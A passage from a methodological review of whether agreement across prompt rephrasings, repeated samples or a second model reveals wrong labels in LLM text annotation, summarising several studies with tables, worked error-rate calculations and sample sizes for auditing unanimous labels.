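| 0.84 | 114 | 86 | 11% |

At 0.55, the extra queries uncover eight more errors than picking items at random would. Discarding the flagged items would remove 152 correct labels along with 48 wrong ones, and the researcher would do better to spend the money on gold labels or a stronger model. At 0.84, inspecting a fifth of the data uncovers more than half of the errors, so the score is well worth using to decide which items people review first. It could also be used to filter training data if the training can tolerate some noise. The unflagged labels would still need testing before anyone relied on them, since about one in nine would be wrong.

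The type of question may explain some of the difference between benchmarks. Wu and colleagues found that repeated sampling had an AUROC of at least 0.79 on the four benchmarks with open answers and at most 0.64 on the two with multiple choice. A model guessing at an open arithmetic problem can give many different wrong numbers. With four options, wrong guesses are more likely to match, and a model biased towards one letter will repeat it.

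How well agreement predicts correct answers also depends on the model. On MMLU statistics, the AUROC of repeated sampling ranged from 0.477 for Llama-3.2 3B, which is no better than chance, to a useful 0.784 for Llama-3.1 405B. A benchmark average is therefore a poor substitute for measuring the AUROC with the model and data that the researcher will use.

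## How well agreement predicts correct labels in annotation work

Results from benchmark questions on how well agreement predicts correctness may not carry over to annotation. In annotation, the model answers the same question about thousands of texts and chooses from a short list of categories. The gold labels are usually human judgments, which can be wrong.

*Best Practices for Text Annotation with Large Language Models* (2024), an early guide, recommended running several paraphrases of a prompt on part of the data and comparing the labels. It called this a "useful shortcut" to learning whether a model can do the coding reliably, "without the need for a validation procedure". The shortcut works only if labels that stay the same when the prompt is reworded are usually correct. Testing this requires gold labels, but many studies of rewording in annotation measure only how stable the labels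 are.

### Sending uncertain items to people

Li, Shi and colleagues (2023), in *CoAnnotating*, did have gold labels. They used disagreement between prompts to divide annotation work between people and ChatGPT (the model gpt-3.5-turbo). Their six data sets covered topics, similarity of meaning, and opinions and conversations, and they cut the larger sets to about 1,000 items. They asked about each item in seven ways. For the task of deciding whether two sentences are paraphrases of each other, the prompts were as follows:

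| Prompt type | What the model had to do |
|---|---|
| Instruction | Label the pair "paraphrase" or "not paraphrase" |
| Swapped sequence | The same, with the sentences placed before the instruction |
| Paraphrase | Classify the relationship between the sentences, using the same two labels |
| True or false | Say whether it is true that the sentences are (or are not) paraphrases |
| Question | Answer "What relationship do the following two sentences have?" |
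| Multiple choice | Choose (A) or (B) |
| Leading question | Agree or disagree with a user who thinks they are (or are not) paraphrases |

The score for each item was the entropy of its seven answers. An evasive reply, such as "I cannot determine the class of the text", counted as an extra label and so raised the entropy. The team assigned the items with the lowest entropy to ChatGPT and took its most common answer as the label. For the rest, they used the labels that human annotators had already given in the data sets, so every human label counted as correct.

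Li and colleagues tested whether low entropy marked good labels by keeping only the items below an entropy threshold and measuring how often ChatGPT's label matched the gold label. As they raised the threshold and let in items with more disagreement, the match rate fell on all six data sets. A label check needs the match rate to fall in this way, but they show the results in graphs and do not state the size of the fall.

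ChatGPT's stated confidence predicted correct labels less reliably than agreement did. On AG News, a set of news stories, 94.3% of items had a confidence between 0.8 and 1, so the scores did little to distinguish one item from another. On MRPC, the set of sentence pairs, labels with higher confidence matched the gold labels less often.

### Varied prompts against one repeated prompt

The team then trained a small classifier, RoBERTa, on the mixture of human and ChatGPT labels and scored it on new items by macro F1. The F1 for a category is high only if the classifier finds most of the items that belong there and adds few that don't. Macro F1 averages these scores over the categories, so a rare category counts as much as a common one.

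For comparison, they also chose ChatGPT's share of the items at random, and by the entropy of its answers when they sent the plain instruction seven times. These are the scores when ChatGPT labelled 60% of the items:

| Data set | Task | Human labels only | Random choice | Varied prompts | One repeated prompt |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| AG News | Topic of a news story | 88.2 | 79.8 | 87.4 | 85.4 |
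| TREC | Type of answer a question calls for | 92.1 | 81.6 | 80.8 | 83.7 |
| Stance | Attitude to abortion in a tweet | 60.2 | 55.0 | 56.8 | 54.0 |
| TempoWiC | Whether a word's meaning differs between two tweets | 57.5 | 46.2 | 55.9 | 52.9 |
| MRPC | Whether two sentences mean the same | 83.4 | 70.3 | 76.6 | 67.7 |
| Conversation | Whether a conversation goes awry | 71.3 | 57.1 | 62.6 | 54.1 |

The team repeated the experiment with ChatGPT labelling 20%, 40% and 80% of the items, bringing the total to 24 comparisons. Varied prompts did better than the repeated prompt in 22 of them, though the paper describes them as "consistently" better. They did worse on TREC at 60%, where they were also worse than random choice, and on AG News at 80% (84.0 against 84.7).

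Varied prompts were better than random choice at picking which items to send to people in 23 of the 24 comparisons, and ten of those differences were statistically significant at the 10% level. Repeating the same prompt was better than random choice in only 14 of the 24, so it gave the researchers very little help in picking items.

The largest gains are probably overstated. The paper reports an improvement of up to 21% over random choice, which matches the TempoWiC result with 60% model labels (55.9 against 46.2). A classifier should generally get worse as model labels replace human ones, yet on both TempoWiC and AG News, random choice scored lower with 60% model labels than with 80%. The two scores at 60% look low by chance. If each had been midway between the scores at 40% and 80%, varied prompts would have gained about 4 points on each data set, instead of 10 on TempoWiC and 8 on AG News.

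Most items had zero entropy under the repeated prompt because ChatGPT gave the same answer all seven times. This largely explains why the repeated prompt did poorly. Suppose 800 of 1,000 news stories have zero entropy and the researcher wants to use the model's labels for 600 stories. Entropy can rule out the other 200, but it can't rank the 800, so the choice of 600 is arbitrary and a wrong label among the 800 is as likely to get through as a right one. Varied prompts left fewer items tied.

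The gain came partly from better selection and partly from the different labels the two methods produced. When ChatGPT labelled everything, there was nothing to select, yet the labels from varied prompts still gave a better classifier on four of the six data sets. The difference was 5.8 points on Stance and 1.2 on AG News. On MRPC it was 0.2 points, compared with 8.9 when ChatGPT labelled 60%, so the varied prompts seem to have helped on that data set mainly by picking out the doubtful items.

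The result also can't be attributed to rewording alone. Of the seven prompts, only the paraphrase and perhaps the open question simply reword the instruction. Others move the text, change the answer format or push the model towards an answer, and any of these changes could have exposed unreliable labels that rewording alone would have missed. This may be why the result differs from that of Wu and colleagues, who found rephrasing slightly worse than repeated sampling on benchmark questions.

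The experiment is also three years old, and gpt-3.5-turbo is far weaker than current models. Li and colleagues add that the model may have seen some of these data sets in training, which would have made its answers more consistent than on new data.

The items with the highest entropy included a story about Sprint launching a video-streaming phone. ChatGPT labeled it business and the gold label was science and technology, but either seems defensible. Another was the TREC question "What does A&W of root beer fame stand for?", which ChatGPT labeled "entity". The gold label is "abbreviation", because the question asks for the words behind an abbreviation, but someone who saw only the category names might easily choose "entity" too.

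### Twenty wordings of one instruction

TREC is also one of the two data sets Liu used to test how much wording alone changes labels. Liu wrote 20 prompts for each task, ten formal and ten conversational, and kept the categories and format the same. GPT-4o mini and the small open model Llama 3.1 8B labelled 500 TREC questions with every prompt. The temperature was zero, so sampling added almost no variation.

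| Model | Lowest accuracy | Mean accuracy | Highest accuracy |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o mini | 54.6% | 71.8% | 80.8% |
| Llama 3.1 8B | 39.2% | 57.8% | 75.6% |

The figures here come from the paper's table. The paper's introduction gives a range of 61% to 90%, which doesn't fit these results for either model.

GPT-4o mini's best prompt began "Examine the meaning of the question and identify the type of answer", and its worst began "If someone asks the following question, what kind of answer are they expecting". Both then listed the same six categories without defining them. The lack of definitions is a more likely cause of the 26-point gap between them than style, since formal prompts averaged 73.7% and conversational ones 69.9%, a difference of only 3.8 points. Without definitions, the boundary between "entity" and "abbreviation" is unclear, so small changes of wording can affect which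 label the model chooses.

A researcher without gold labels would see only how often the prompts agreed, which is a poor guide to which prompt is accurate. GPT-4o mini's best and worst prompts could have agreed on anywhere from 35% of the questions, if they never got the same one wrong, to 74%, if the worst prompt gave the same wrong label every time the best one was wrong. Even Liu's low-accuracy prompts often agreed with others, because prompts also agree when they make the same mistakes.

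Agreement on a single question can still be informative when the prompts are inaccurate in different ways. Liu did not report how often matching labels were correct, but the averages for GPT-4o mini on TREC set a minimum. Two prompts gave the same label 71% of the time on average. When they gave different labels, at most one was right, so the accuracy of those answers can't have been above 50%. For the overall accuracy to reach 71.8%, the accuracy of the matching labels must have been at least

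$$\frac{0.718 - 0.29\times 0.5}{0.71} \approx 0.81$$

Keeping only the questions on which two prompts gave the same answer would therefore have raised accuracy by at least nine percentage points while retaining 71% of the questions. The same reasoning applies whenever average accuracy is above 50% and the prompts sometimes disagree.

Agreement did not reliably indicate correct labels on Liu's other task, which was to rate 1,200 statements on PolitiFact's six levels of truth. Exact accuracy was only about 30%, while pairs of prompts agreed on 46% to 71% of the statements. Both prompts in a pair can be right on at most about 30% of the statements, so if they agreed on 60%, at most about half of the matching labels were correct.

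Liu describes this pattern as "stubborn consistency", in which the model relies on memorised facts and gives the same wrong answer whatever the wording. The evidence for this is mixed. Liu bases the claim on a low standard deviation of agreement across pairs of prompts, but that shows only that the rate of agreement was similar for each pair. The exact labels still changed on 29% to 54% of the statements.

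Liu's more lenient score gives credit for ratings close to the gold rating, and it hardly varied between prompts. GPT-4o mini averaged 0.763 and Llama 0.709. But Liu sampled 200 statements from each of the six levels, so a program that always answered "half true" would have scored 0.70, if the levels are equally spaced, and agreed with itself perfectly. High agreement on a scale like this may mean only that the model chooses ratings near the middle.

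### What a majority vote changes

Liu also tested using the majority label from a group of prompts instead of the label from a single prompt. On TREC, agreement between GPT-4o mini's labels rose from 71% with single prompts to close to 90% with groups of five and about 95% with groups of ten. Some of this rise may come from overlap between the groups. If Liu drew them at random from the same 20 prompts, two groups of ten would share five prompts on average.

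The effect on correctness is much less certain. Liu reports in the introduction that accuracy rose by about 9%, but gives no accuracy figures for the vote in the results. The figures for the vote's effect on variation are also unreliable. Liu writes that the standard deviation "dropped by 0.8", perhaps meaning 80%, though it started at only about 0.1.

Taking a majority vote across wordings can make labels more repeatable without making them more accurate. Suppose a question has two possible labels and 70% of all reasonable wordings lead the model to the wrong one. A randomly chosen wording gives the right label 30% of the time, and two such wordings agree 58% of the time. The majority label from nine randomly chosen wordings is right only 10% of the time, but two such votes agree 82% of the time. If 70% of wordings led to the right label instead, agreement would rise by the same amount,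 but accuracy would go from 70% to 90%. The rise in agreement doesn't show that the labels have improved.

A vote probably helped overall on TREC, where most of GPT-4o mini's answers were right. This may not hold for other data, since Faghih and colleagues found that votes over rephrasings slightly lowered accuracy in most of their benchmark tests.

### Stable and unstable labels in Farsi

In *When LLMs Annotate*, Panahi, Kelleher and Nedumpozhimana (2026) tested whether stable labels are correct, using 750 pairs of Farsi sentences with human gold labels. Six models labelled each pair by whether the first sentence (the "premise") entails the second (the "hypothesis"), contradicts it or does neither ("neutral"). Each model did this under eight prompts, which varied the language of the instructions (English or Farsi), their length (short or longer) and the order of the two sentences. The prompts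 always marked which sentence was the premise and which was the hypothesis, so reversing their order did not change the correct answer.

Accuracy ranged from 61% for the open model Aya-23 to 83% for Claude Opus 4, each under a single prompt. Sentence order affected stability more than the language or length of the instruction, and all six models were generally more accurate when the premise came first. Some of the disagreement therefore came from prompts that put the premise second. A researcher who tested the prompts on a small gold sample would probably drop those and have fewer flags to deal with.

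The team then selected the pairs for which a model gave the same label under all eight prompts. Claude Opus 4 and GPT-4o had more of these pairs than the open models, and a larger share of their labels for them were correct. Aya-23 and Qwen3-30B were more often consistently wrong. Agreement across all eight prompts was therefore a better sign of a correct label for strong models than for weak ones, so an agreement threshold chosen for one model may not suit another.

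The paper gives enough detail about Claude Opus 4 to estimate how well a rule requiring unanimous labels would have worked. The model's label changed at least once on 198 pairs, so the rule would have flagged 26% of the data. On 97 of the flagged pairs (49%), its label differed from the gold label. At the 83% accuracy of its best prompt, Claude would have made about 128 errors, leaving roughly 30 among the 552 unflagged pairs, an error rate of 5% to 6%. This estimate is rough because the model was less accurate under its other prompts. Even if its overall accuracy was 78%, the error rate among unflagged pairs would have been about 12%, still far below the 49% among flagged pairs.

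When Panahi and colleagues read the 97 pairs by hand, they traced most of the differences to weaknesses in the gold labels. Many of the sentences were ambiguous or too short to support a definite answer. In one pair, the premise is "For many years, these things no longer make me happy." The hypothesis is that celebrations are always pleasant but that very few things please the speaker at their present age. The gold label is "entailment". When asked to explain its reasoning, GPT-4o-mini answered "entailment", "neutral" and "contradiction" under three different prompts, each time with a plausible argument. Nakamura and colleagues similarly report that models disagree most on the political texts that also divide people.

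The team removed or relabelled the doubtful items and retested the six models. Accuracy rose for all of them, by up to several percentage points. This doesn't confirm that the original gold labels were wrong, because the review concentrated on items where Claude's label was unstable, and removing items on which a model differs from the gold label automatically raises its accuracy. The team treats the new figures as upper bounds. The results still suggest that a flag in annotation work often marks a doubtful item as well as a doubtful model answer.

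### Checks that measure only stability

Several other projects have measured agreement across prompts without checking the labels against gold labels. Barrie and colleagues did so for twelve tasks, paired to show what makes labels unstable. Sorting survey answers into twelve political issues was less stable than sorting them into six. Predicting people's votes was less stable when the profiles left out party and ideology. Clear evidence in the text and sharply defined categories both made labels more stable. They presumably make labels more accurate too, so there is some reason to expect stability and accuracy to go together.

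Barrie and colleagues describe stability as necessary but not sufficient for accuracy, yet they also warn that unstable labels need not be inaccurate. These statements are compatible if the first is about all the wordings together. If every wording is highly accurate, their labels must agree on most items. But one wording can be accurate even when labels from the full set of wordings disagree widely, as with GPT-4o mini's best prompt on TREC. Low stability is therefore a reason to test the preferred prompt against gold labels before rejecting it.

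In business research, Camuffo and colleagues found that small choices, such as the wording of the prompt or the model used, could shift results by 12 to 85 percentage points. They also warn that a low error rate doesn't prevent false findings when the errors follow a pattern. Labels that are 95% accurate can still produce a false finding if most of the mistakes fall on one of the groups being compared. Average agreement can't reveal this pattern either, so researchers comparing groups should check agreement and errors within each group.

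In *Global Automation Atlas* (October 2026), Garg, Crosta and Baier had Gemini 3.1 Flash-Lite rate how far current technology could take over each of 18,797 work tasks in 124 countries, from 0 (no credible automation) to 3 (extensive automation). They counted ratings of 2 or 3 as "exposed". To test the wording, they had GPT-5.4 rewrite the instructions three times, changing the sentences and the order of sections but keeping the definitions' numerical thresholds and the permitted labels. Gemini then applied each version to 1,000 tasks, without reference to any country.

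The three versions agreed with the original in 88.7%, 87.0% and 84.3% of cases on whether a task was exposed. The sample contained equal numbers of tasks from each of the four levels, so half had originally counted as exposed and chance alone would give 50% agreement. Corrected for chance, the three figures become 0.77, 0.74 and 0.69, a little below Barrie and colleagues' guideline of 0.8.

Garg and colleagues also report that 96% to 98% of the new ratings were within one level of the original, so most changes were small. But a model that always answered "1" would have been within one level on 75% of this sample. Even a one-level change can affect the study's main results, which are shares of exposed tasks, because a change from 1 to 2 turns an unexposed task into an exposed one.

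If each task is either exposed or not, and the rewritten instructions kept their meaning, the 15.7% disagreement with the third version means that the two sets of labels were wrong at least 7.9% of the time on average. The true rate could be much higher. When the team gave the original instructions to a different model, GPT-5.4 mini, the two models agreed on exposure only 75.1% of the time. That comparison covered nearly all the tasks rather than the balanced sample, so the figures aren't strictly comparable, but they suggest that rewording alone missed much of the uncertainty.

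The team says that these checks assess stability, not accuracy, because models and prompts can agree by sharing errors. For outside evidence, it compared the ratings with earlier measures and with data on the technology that firms use. On the 98 tasks rated by people in an earlier study, the correlation with the human ratings was 0.75. This supports the broad ranking of tasks but can't show which individual labels are wrong.

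## Wrong labels that every rephrasing repeats

If a model gives the same wrong label under every wording, the check finds no disagreement and misses the error. In the earlier Bayes example, the check became nearly useless once 80% of the wrong labels were the same under every wording. Anyone using the check therefore needs to know where such errors come from, how common they are, and what other methods can find them.

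### How a wrong label survives rewording

A model may have learned something false. One example in *Rethinking Hallucinations* (Ganesh, Shokri and Farnadi, 2026) is the question of who was the first person in the US civil rights movement to refuse to give up her bus seat to a white passenger. Llama 3 8B Instruct, a small open model, kept answering Rosa Parks, but the answer key lists Claudette Colvin, who refused nine months earlier. The Parks story is far more common online, and rewording the question doesn't change what the model read in training.

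A model may also take a shortcut from a familiar phrase. Asked why it is a bad idea to give a mouse a cookie, the same model kept answering that the mouse will probably ask for a glass of milk, which is the plot of a children's picture book. The correct answer in the key is that fatty, sugary food is bad for mice. A rephrasing that keeps "mouse" and "cookie" will probably keep the shortcut too. "Why shouldn't people feed biscuits to pet rodents?" is more likely to avoid it. *When the Wrong Key Wins* (2026) describes a detector built on this idea, which removes influential keywords from a question and uses the effect on the model to predict whether its original answer was wrong. The method needs many queries per question and works best when only a few words cause the error.

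The position of an option in a multiple-choice question can affect whether a model chooses it. Ding tested two GPT-4.1 models on 48 science questions whose correct answers were spread evenly over the letters A to D. The models chose D only about 15% of the time, and they still avoided it after Ding shuffled the options. A model with this bias may miss a correct answer at D under every wording that keeps the options in the same order.

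The last cause, a misread category definition, matters most in annotation. Suppose a codebook counts a football post as offensive only if it attacks a group of people, but the model uses the everyday meaning of "offensive". It will label "The referee is a clown" offensive however the researcher phrases the question. Keeping the category's name and definition the same in every rephrasing is still the best way to stop the question's meaning from drifting, but then the rephrasings never test whether the model understood the definition.

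### Errors that survive repeated sampling

Tan, Sun and colleagues (2025), in *Too Consistent to Detect*, studied what they call self-consistent errors. They recorded the model's default answer, made by always picking the most probable next word, and then drew 15 more answers with some randomness. If the default answer is wrong and the other 15 all mean the same thing as it does, the error is self-consistent. If any of them differs in meaning, the error is inconsistent.

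The researchers counted inconsistent and self-consistent errors in nine open models, with 1 billion to 72 billion parameters, on science and trivia questions. Larger models made far fewer inconsistent errors, but about as many self-consistent errors or slightly more. Self-consistent errors therefore made up a larger share of the larger models' mistakes.

Some of these errors may come from mistakes in the answer key. A good model will contradict a wrong key every time, and a larger model will do so at least as often. Tan and colleagues checked 300 of their automatic grades by hand and found one disagreement, but that tested the grading, not the key. They also used a fairly low temperature of 0.5, and more randomness would probably have made some of the errors less consistent.

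They then tested how well several scores separate correct answers from each kind of error. One was semantic entropy, Farquhar and colleagues' measure of how much repeated answers differ in meaning. These are its AUROCs:

| Model | Science, self-consistent errors | Science, inconsistent errors | Trivia, self-consistent errors | Trivia, inconsistent errors |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Llama 3.1 8B | 0.46 | 0.88 | 0.52 | 0.92 |
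| Qwen2.5 7B | 0.48 | 0.82 | 0.45 | 0.91 |
| Qwen2.5 14B | 0.54 | 0.88 | 0.44 | 0.91 |
| Mistral 12B | 0.36 | 0.82 | 0.45 | 0.91 |

The low figures follow almost directly from the definition. A self-consistent error has an entropy of about zero, so a correct answer can at best tie with it. If 92% of the correct answers are also unanimous and the other 8% look less reliable than the errors, the AUROC is 0.46, because each tie counts as half.

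A check can get worse as a model improves if a larger share of the remaining errors is self-consistent. The AUROC over all errors is the average of the AUROCs for the two kinds of error, weighted by how common each kind is. With the Llama model's figures for science, it would be 0.75 if 30% of the errors were self-consistent, but only 0.59 if 70% were.

Other signals did somewhat better on self-consistent errors. When the team asked each model whether its own answer was true and used the probability it gave to "True", the AUROC was 0.53 to 0.75. A small classifier trained on the numbers inside the model reached 0.75 to 0.86, but it needs gold labels for training and access to those numbers, which companies often withhold.

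### High agreement on hard questions

Ding measured the same problem with 265,000 answers. The data came from 53 people on a graduate course, who asked three GPT-4.1 models difficult questions 50 times each. Some questions were four-option science questions from GPQA, and the others came from AIME, a mathematics competition whose answers are whole numbers from 0 to 999.

Ding calculated the rank correlation between the agreement share and whether the majority answer was correct. A value of 0 means no relation, and higher values mean a stronger one. The correlation ranged from 0.20 to 0.59 across models, prompting styles and question sets. The full-sized GPT-4.1 had the lowest value on each question set, 0.20 on GPQA and 0.31 on AIME.

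GPT-4.1's error rate was 52% on all the GPQA questions, compared with the 48% mentioned earlier for questions on which at least 80% of its answers agreed. Keeping only the high-agreement answers would have discarded 23% of the data and lowered the error rate by only four percentage points. The smaller GPT-4.1 mini did better when it reasoned step by step, with an error rate of 42% overall and 28% among high-agreement answers.

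Ding also asked three Claude models 48 of the GPQA questions, ten times each. High-agreement answers were wrong 20% of the time for Sonnet 4.6, 36% for Opus 4.7 and 43% for Haiku 4.5. Opus gave the most consistent answers but was slightly less accurate than Sonnet. Current models get more of these questions right, but their remaining errors may be just as consistent.

Both studies mainly used repeated sampling. They show that many errors recur when a researcher repeats the same prompt, but a different wording might reveal some of them.

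### How many of these errors does rephrasing expose?

In an example from *SAC3* (Zhang, Li and colleagues, 2023), ChatGPT repeatedly said that 3691 is not a prime number. When the question was rephrased as "Is the number 3691 prime?" or "Can 3691 only be divided by 1 and 3691?", it correctly said that 3691 is prime. Its reasons were inconsistent even before the rephrasing, since it gave the factors as 7 and 13 in one reply and 7 and 19 in another. A check that records only the yes or no would miss this inconsistency.

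The team built one set of 500 questions about prime numbers and another of 500 about US senators, such as whether any senator from North Dakota had studied at MIT. They attached a wrong answer to each question and flagged that answer if more than half of the model's new answers contradicted it. They compared two ways of getting the new answers, asking the original question ten times and asking each of ten rephrasings once.

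| Questions | Model | Errors flagged by repeated sampling | Errors flagged by rephrasing | Share of missed errors that rephrasing caught |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Primes | GPT-3.5 | 48% | 93% | at least 87% |
| Primes | GPT-4 | 38% | 91% | at least 86% |
| Primes | PaLM 2 | 27% | 90% | at least 87% |
| Senators | GPT-3.5 | 30% | 97% | at least 96% |
| Senators | GPT-4 | 18% | 62% | at least 53% |
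| Senators | PaLM 2 | 19% | 66% | at least 58% |

The last column is a minimum calculated from the other two. With GPT-3.5 on primes, repeated sampling missed 51.8% of the errors and rephrasing missed 6.8%. Even if repeated sampling also missed every error that rephrasing missed, rephrasing must have caught 45 of the 51.8 points, or 87%.

These seemingly excellent results came from an unusually easy test. Every number in the first set is prime, so the correct answer is always yes and the planted answer is always no. A model that answered yes to every rephrased question would have exposed every error, even if it couldn't identify primes. In the senator set, the correct answer is always no, so a model that always answered no would have done equally well. A fair test would also need to include numbers that aren't prime, with "yes" as the planted error.

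The gain was much smaller on ordinary questions. Zhang and colleagues hand-checked GPT-3.5's answers to 250 questions from each of two general-knowledge sets. Rephrasing raised the AUROC from 0.742 to 0.813 on one set and from 0.705 to 0.772 on the other. These results are better than those Wu and colleagues found for rephrasing, but many errors still go undetected.

Faghih and colleagues later used rephrasings with better quality control. Among the questions that GPT-4.1 failed in the original wording, at least one rephrasing led to the correct answer for 20% in SimpleQA, 45% in TruthfulQA and 48% in GSM8K. A check that required every answer to match would flag all of these errors. It would also flag some questions where the model gave several different wrong answers, so the true share of exposed errors is higher.

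Larger models' errors were harder to expose by rephrasing on GSM8K, a set of school mathematics problems. When the models answered without step-by-step reasoning, at least one rephrasing produced a correct answer for 69% of the problems that the smallest Qwen3 model had failed, but only 46% of those that the largest had failed. This fits the pattern Tan and colleagues found with repeated sampling. The pattern did not hold on the two factual benchmarks. On SimpleQA, rephrasing produced correct answers for almost none of the smallest model's failures and 5% of the largest model's, presumably because the smallest model didn't know the answers.

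Ding's data are also relevant because the participants wrote their own prompts. For 50% of the GPQA questions, at least one participant got a confidently wrong result from GPT-4.1, meaning that at least 80% of the answers agreed and at most 30% were correct. For 28% of the questions, every participant who asked got such a result. That is more than half of the questions on which any participant's prompt misled the model. On two questions, the model answered C every time for everyone who asked, when the correct answer in the key was B.

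That comparison is rough. On average, only two or three people asked the same model the same question, and classmates may have shared prompts. They also varied the instructions around the question but not the question itself. Ding adds that a few of the GPQA questions seem to be ambiguous or have the wrong answer key.

Other changes to the prompt can leave even more errors unchanged. Ganesh and colleagues asked 16 open models questions from TruthfulQA under 50 prompts that differed only in the order of the worked examples. Llama 3 8B Instruct gave the same answer under all 50 prompts on 83% of the questions, but its average accuracy was 39%, so it must have been wrong under all 50 on at least 44% of the questions. Those questions account for more than 70% of its errors. TruthfulQA is an extreme case because its questions are meant to invite common misconceptions.

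None of these studies measured how often careful rephrasing changes the errors that persist through repeated sampling on ordinary questions. The evidence suggests that rephrasing exposes a substantial minority of a strong model's errors on some tasks, perhaps half on school mathematics, and far fewer on obscure facts.

### Asking a second model

A second model may not share the first one's false beliefs or habits. Tan and colleagues gave Llama 3.1 70B the questions on which Qwen2.5 14B made self-consistent errors, and it consistently made the same error on only 9.6% of them.

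Ding's results look much worse. GPT-4.1 chose the same wrong option as Claude Haiku on 10 of the 15 questions both got wrong, as Sonnet on 10 of 14, and as Opus on 6 of 12. Given how often each model picked each letter, they would have matched between 27% and 38% of the time by chance.

These figures measure different things. Tan and colleagues divide the shared errors by all of one model's self-consistent errors, including those on questions the other model gets right. Ding counts only questions that both models get wrong. *Inferred Generative-Process Diversity Predicts Correlated Failure Across Language Models* (2026) divides instead by all the cases where at least one model is wrong. The resulting values ranged from 0.02 to 0.47 for four pairs of models on GPQA.

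An invented example shows how much the choice matters. Models A and B answer the same 1,000 questions. A gets 100 wrong and B gets 80 wrong. Both get 30 of these questions wrong, and on 10 of those they give the same wrong answer.

| What the 10 shared errors are divided by | Result |
|---|---|
| All of A's errors (100) | 10% |
| Questions that both get wrong (30) | 33% |
| Questions that at least one gets wrong (150) | 7% |

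The first row is the most useful for checking A's labels because it gives the share of A's errors that B would repeat. B would disagree with A on the other 90 errors, but also on 50 questions that A had answered correctly, so only 90 of the 140 flagged labels would be wrong.

Ding's figures can be converted to a roughly comparable rate. GPT-4.1 gets about half of the 46 shared questions wrong, so Opus repeats about a quarter of its errors and Haiku about two fifths. Both rates are still well above 9.6%. Part of the gap probably comes from the format, since two models are more likely to share a wrong answer when there are only three to choose from. Tan and colleagues also counted an error as shared only if the Llama model gave it every time.

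*Correlated Errors in Large Language Models* (Kim, Garg and colleagues, 2025), a much larger study, supports the more cautious view. It compared 71 models on one public leaderboard of multiple-choice questions and 349 on another. When two models were both wrong, they gave the same wrong answer 60% of the time on the first leaderboard, where picking wrong answers at random would give 33%. On the second, which had more options per question, they matched 42% of the time, compared with 13% at random. Errors were more similar between models from the same company, and also between more accurate models, even from different companies.

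A second model can therefore make labels look more accurate than they are. Kim and colleagues graded models against another model's answers. This overstated the accuracy of weaker models, because mistakes they shared with the grading model counted as correct. Kim and colleagues recommend calibrating each pair of models against gold labels.

A weak second model can also make checking worse. Zhang and colleagues tested two small open models as checkers for GPT-3.5. With the better one, AUROC rose from 0.813 to 0.880 on one general-knowledge set but fell from 0.772 to 0.727 on the other. On the senator questions, both checkers often refused to answer and missed more than half of the planted errors.

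Tan and colleagues instead have the second model read the first model's answer, and a small classifier predicts from the second model's internal numbers whether the answer is correct. Combining this classifier with the one for the first model raised the AUROC on self-consistent errors from 0.75–0.86 to 0.81–0.93. Even a second model with 3 billion parameters helped a little, and larger ones helped more. This is the best result on such errors among those covered here, but like the original classifier, the method requires gold labels and open models.

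Most researchers can only compare the model's answers with those of a second model. The best second model is one from a different company that is about as accurate as the first. It needs to label only the data points that the first model labeled the same way under every rephrasing, since the rephrasing check has already flagged the rest.

### Checking against outside information

When several models have learned the same false claim, asking more models won't help much, but consulting a reliable text might. *Not One Belief* (2026) describes an experiment with 81 trivia questions that Qwen2.5 7B had answered wrongly twice. Asking again, for up to ten turns in all, corrected three of the answers, and starting a new conversation corrected none. Supplying the correct answer corrected 75% to 95%, depending on how the message was worded.

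Researchers who need the model won't have the correct answer to give it, but they could give it a relevant source, such as an encyclopaedia article. The result suggests that the model would often follow the source, though it might be just as likely to repeat a mistake in it.

The same experiment tested a simpler method, letting the model decline to answer when it wasn't confident. It declined on 94% of the questions it kept getting wrong, but also on 62% of those it kept getting right. So declining is some evidence that a label is wrong, but discarding every label where the model declined would also remove most of the correct ones.

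Ganesh and colleagues tested automatic retrieval, in which a search program finds a Wikipedia passage and adds it to the prompt. Many more answers became consistently correct. Some errors that had been the same under every prompt also began to vary, because reworded questions led the program to different passages. This variation is useful in a label check because it lets the checker flag the error, although Ganesh and colleagues treat it as a drawback. Searching separately for each rephrasing is therefore better than reusing one passage, which could mislead the model every time.

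To catch labels that are wrong because the model misread a definition, someone who knows what the codebook means has to check them, because you can't look up in an encyclopaedia whether a post is offensive under a particular codebook.

### Auditing the unanimous labels

People often review only the data points whose labels change with the wording, so they miss the errors that every wording repeats. A researcher should also have someone who hasn't seen the model's answers label a random sample of the data points that got the same label every time.

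The sample can be fairly small. If a fraction $e$ of the unanimous labels is wrong, the chance that a random sample of $n$ contains no errors is

$$(1-e)^n$$

If 2% of the labels are wrong, the chance that a sample of 149 contains no errors is just under 5%. So if the auditor checks 149 labels and finds no errors, the researcher can be 95% confident that the error rate is below 2%. The table gives the sample sizes for other limits, including plans that allow one error.

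| Error rate to rule out | Labels to check, no errors allowed | Labels to check, one error allowed |
|---|---|---|
| 5% | 59 | 93 |
| 2% | 149 | 236 |
| 1% | 299 | 473 |

The researcher has to choose the plan beforehand, because starting with 149 labels and extending the sample after finding an error would make the result look more certain than it is.

In the football example, 880 of the 1,000 posts had unanimous labels. Suppose the auditor checks 150 of them and finds six errors, a rate of 4%. The true rate could plausibly be from 2% to 8%, which would mean about 16 to 74 wrong labels among the 880. If that is too many, the six errors may show why the model mislabeled them. If all six are insults aimed at referees, for instance, the model has probably misread the definition, and the researcher can correct the prompt and label the posts again.

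A random sample gives little information about rare labels. If only 40 of the 880 posts are labelled offensive, a sample of 150 will contain about seven of them, so it makes sense to check all 40. Auditors also need time to look facts up, because someone working from memory might well make the same mistake and answer "Rosa Parks".

The audit works well with a second model. Suppose the second model disagrees with 60 of the 880 unanimous labels. The auditor checks all 60, where errors are probably most common, and corrects any that are wrong. The auditor then checks a random sample of 149 from the 820 labels that both models support. If none of those 149 is wrong, the researcher can be 95% confident that fewer than 2% of the 820 are wrong. The two checks take 209 human judgments in total.

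## Flagged data points: errors, ambiguous cases and what to do with them

The audit in the football example covers the 880 posts that got the same label under every wording, but the researcher still has to deal with the 120 flagged posts. Some have a wrong label because the model misread a joke or slang. Others have a correct label but were flagged because a rephrasing changed the question's meaning. The rest are posts that careful people would disagree about, so neither answer is clearly wrong. Each kind needs different treatment, and the flag alone doesn't show which kind a post is.

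### Models waver on texts that divide people

Nakamura and colleagues had seven open models label their 1,400 political texts under 64 prompts each. They made the prompts by switching six components on or off, including the definition of the category, the classification rules and an instruction to reason step by step. For each text they then calculated

$$2p(1-p)$$

where $p$ is the share of prompts that produced a yes. This is the chance that two prompts picked at random give different labels. The table shows the average for five of the models, in the seven studies where the three human coders agreed best.

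| Model | Texts on which all three coders agreed | Texts that divided the coders |
|---|---|---|
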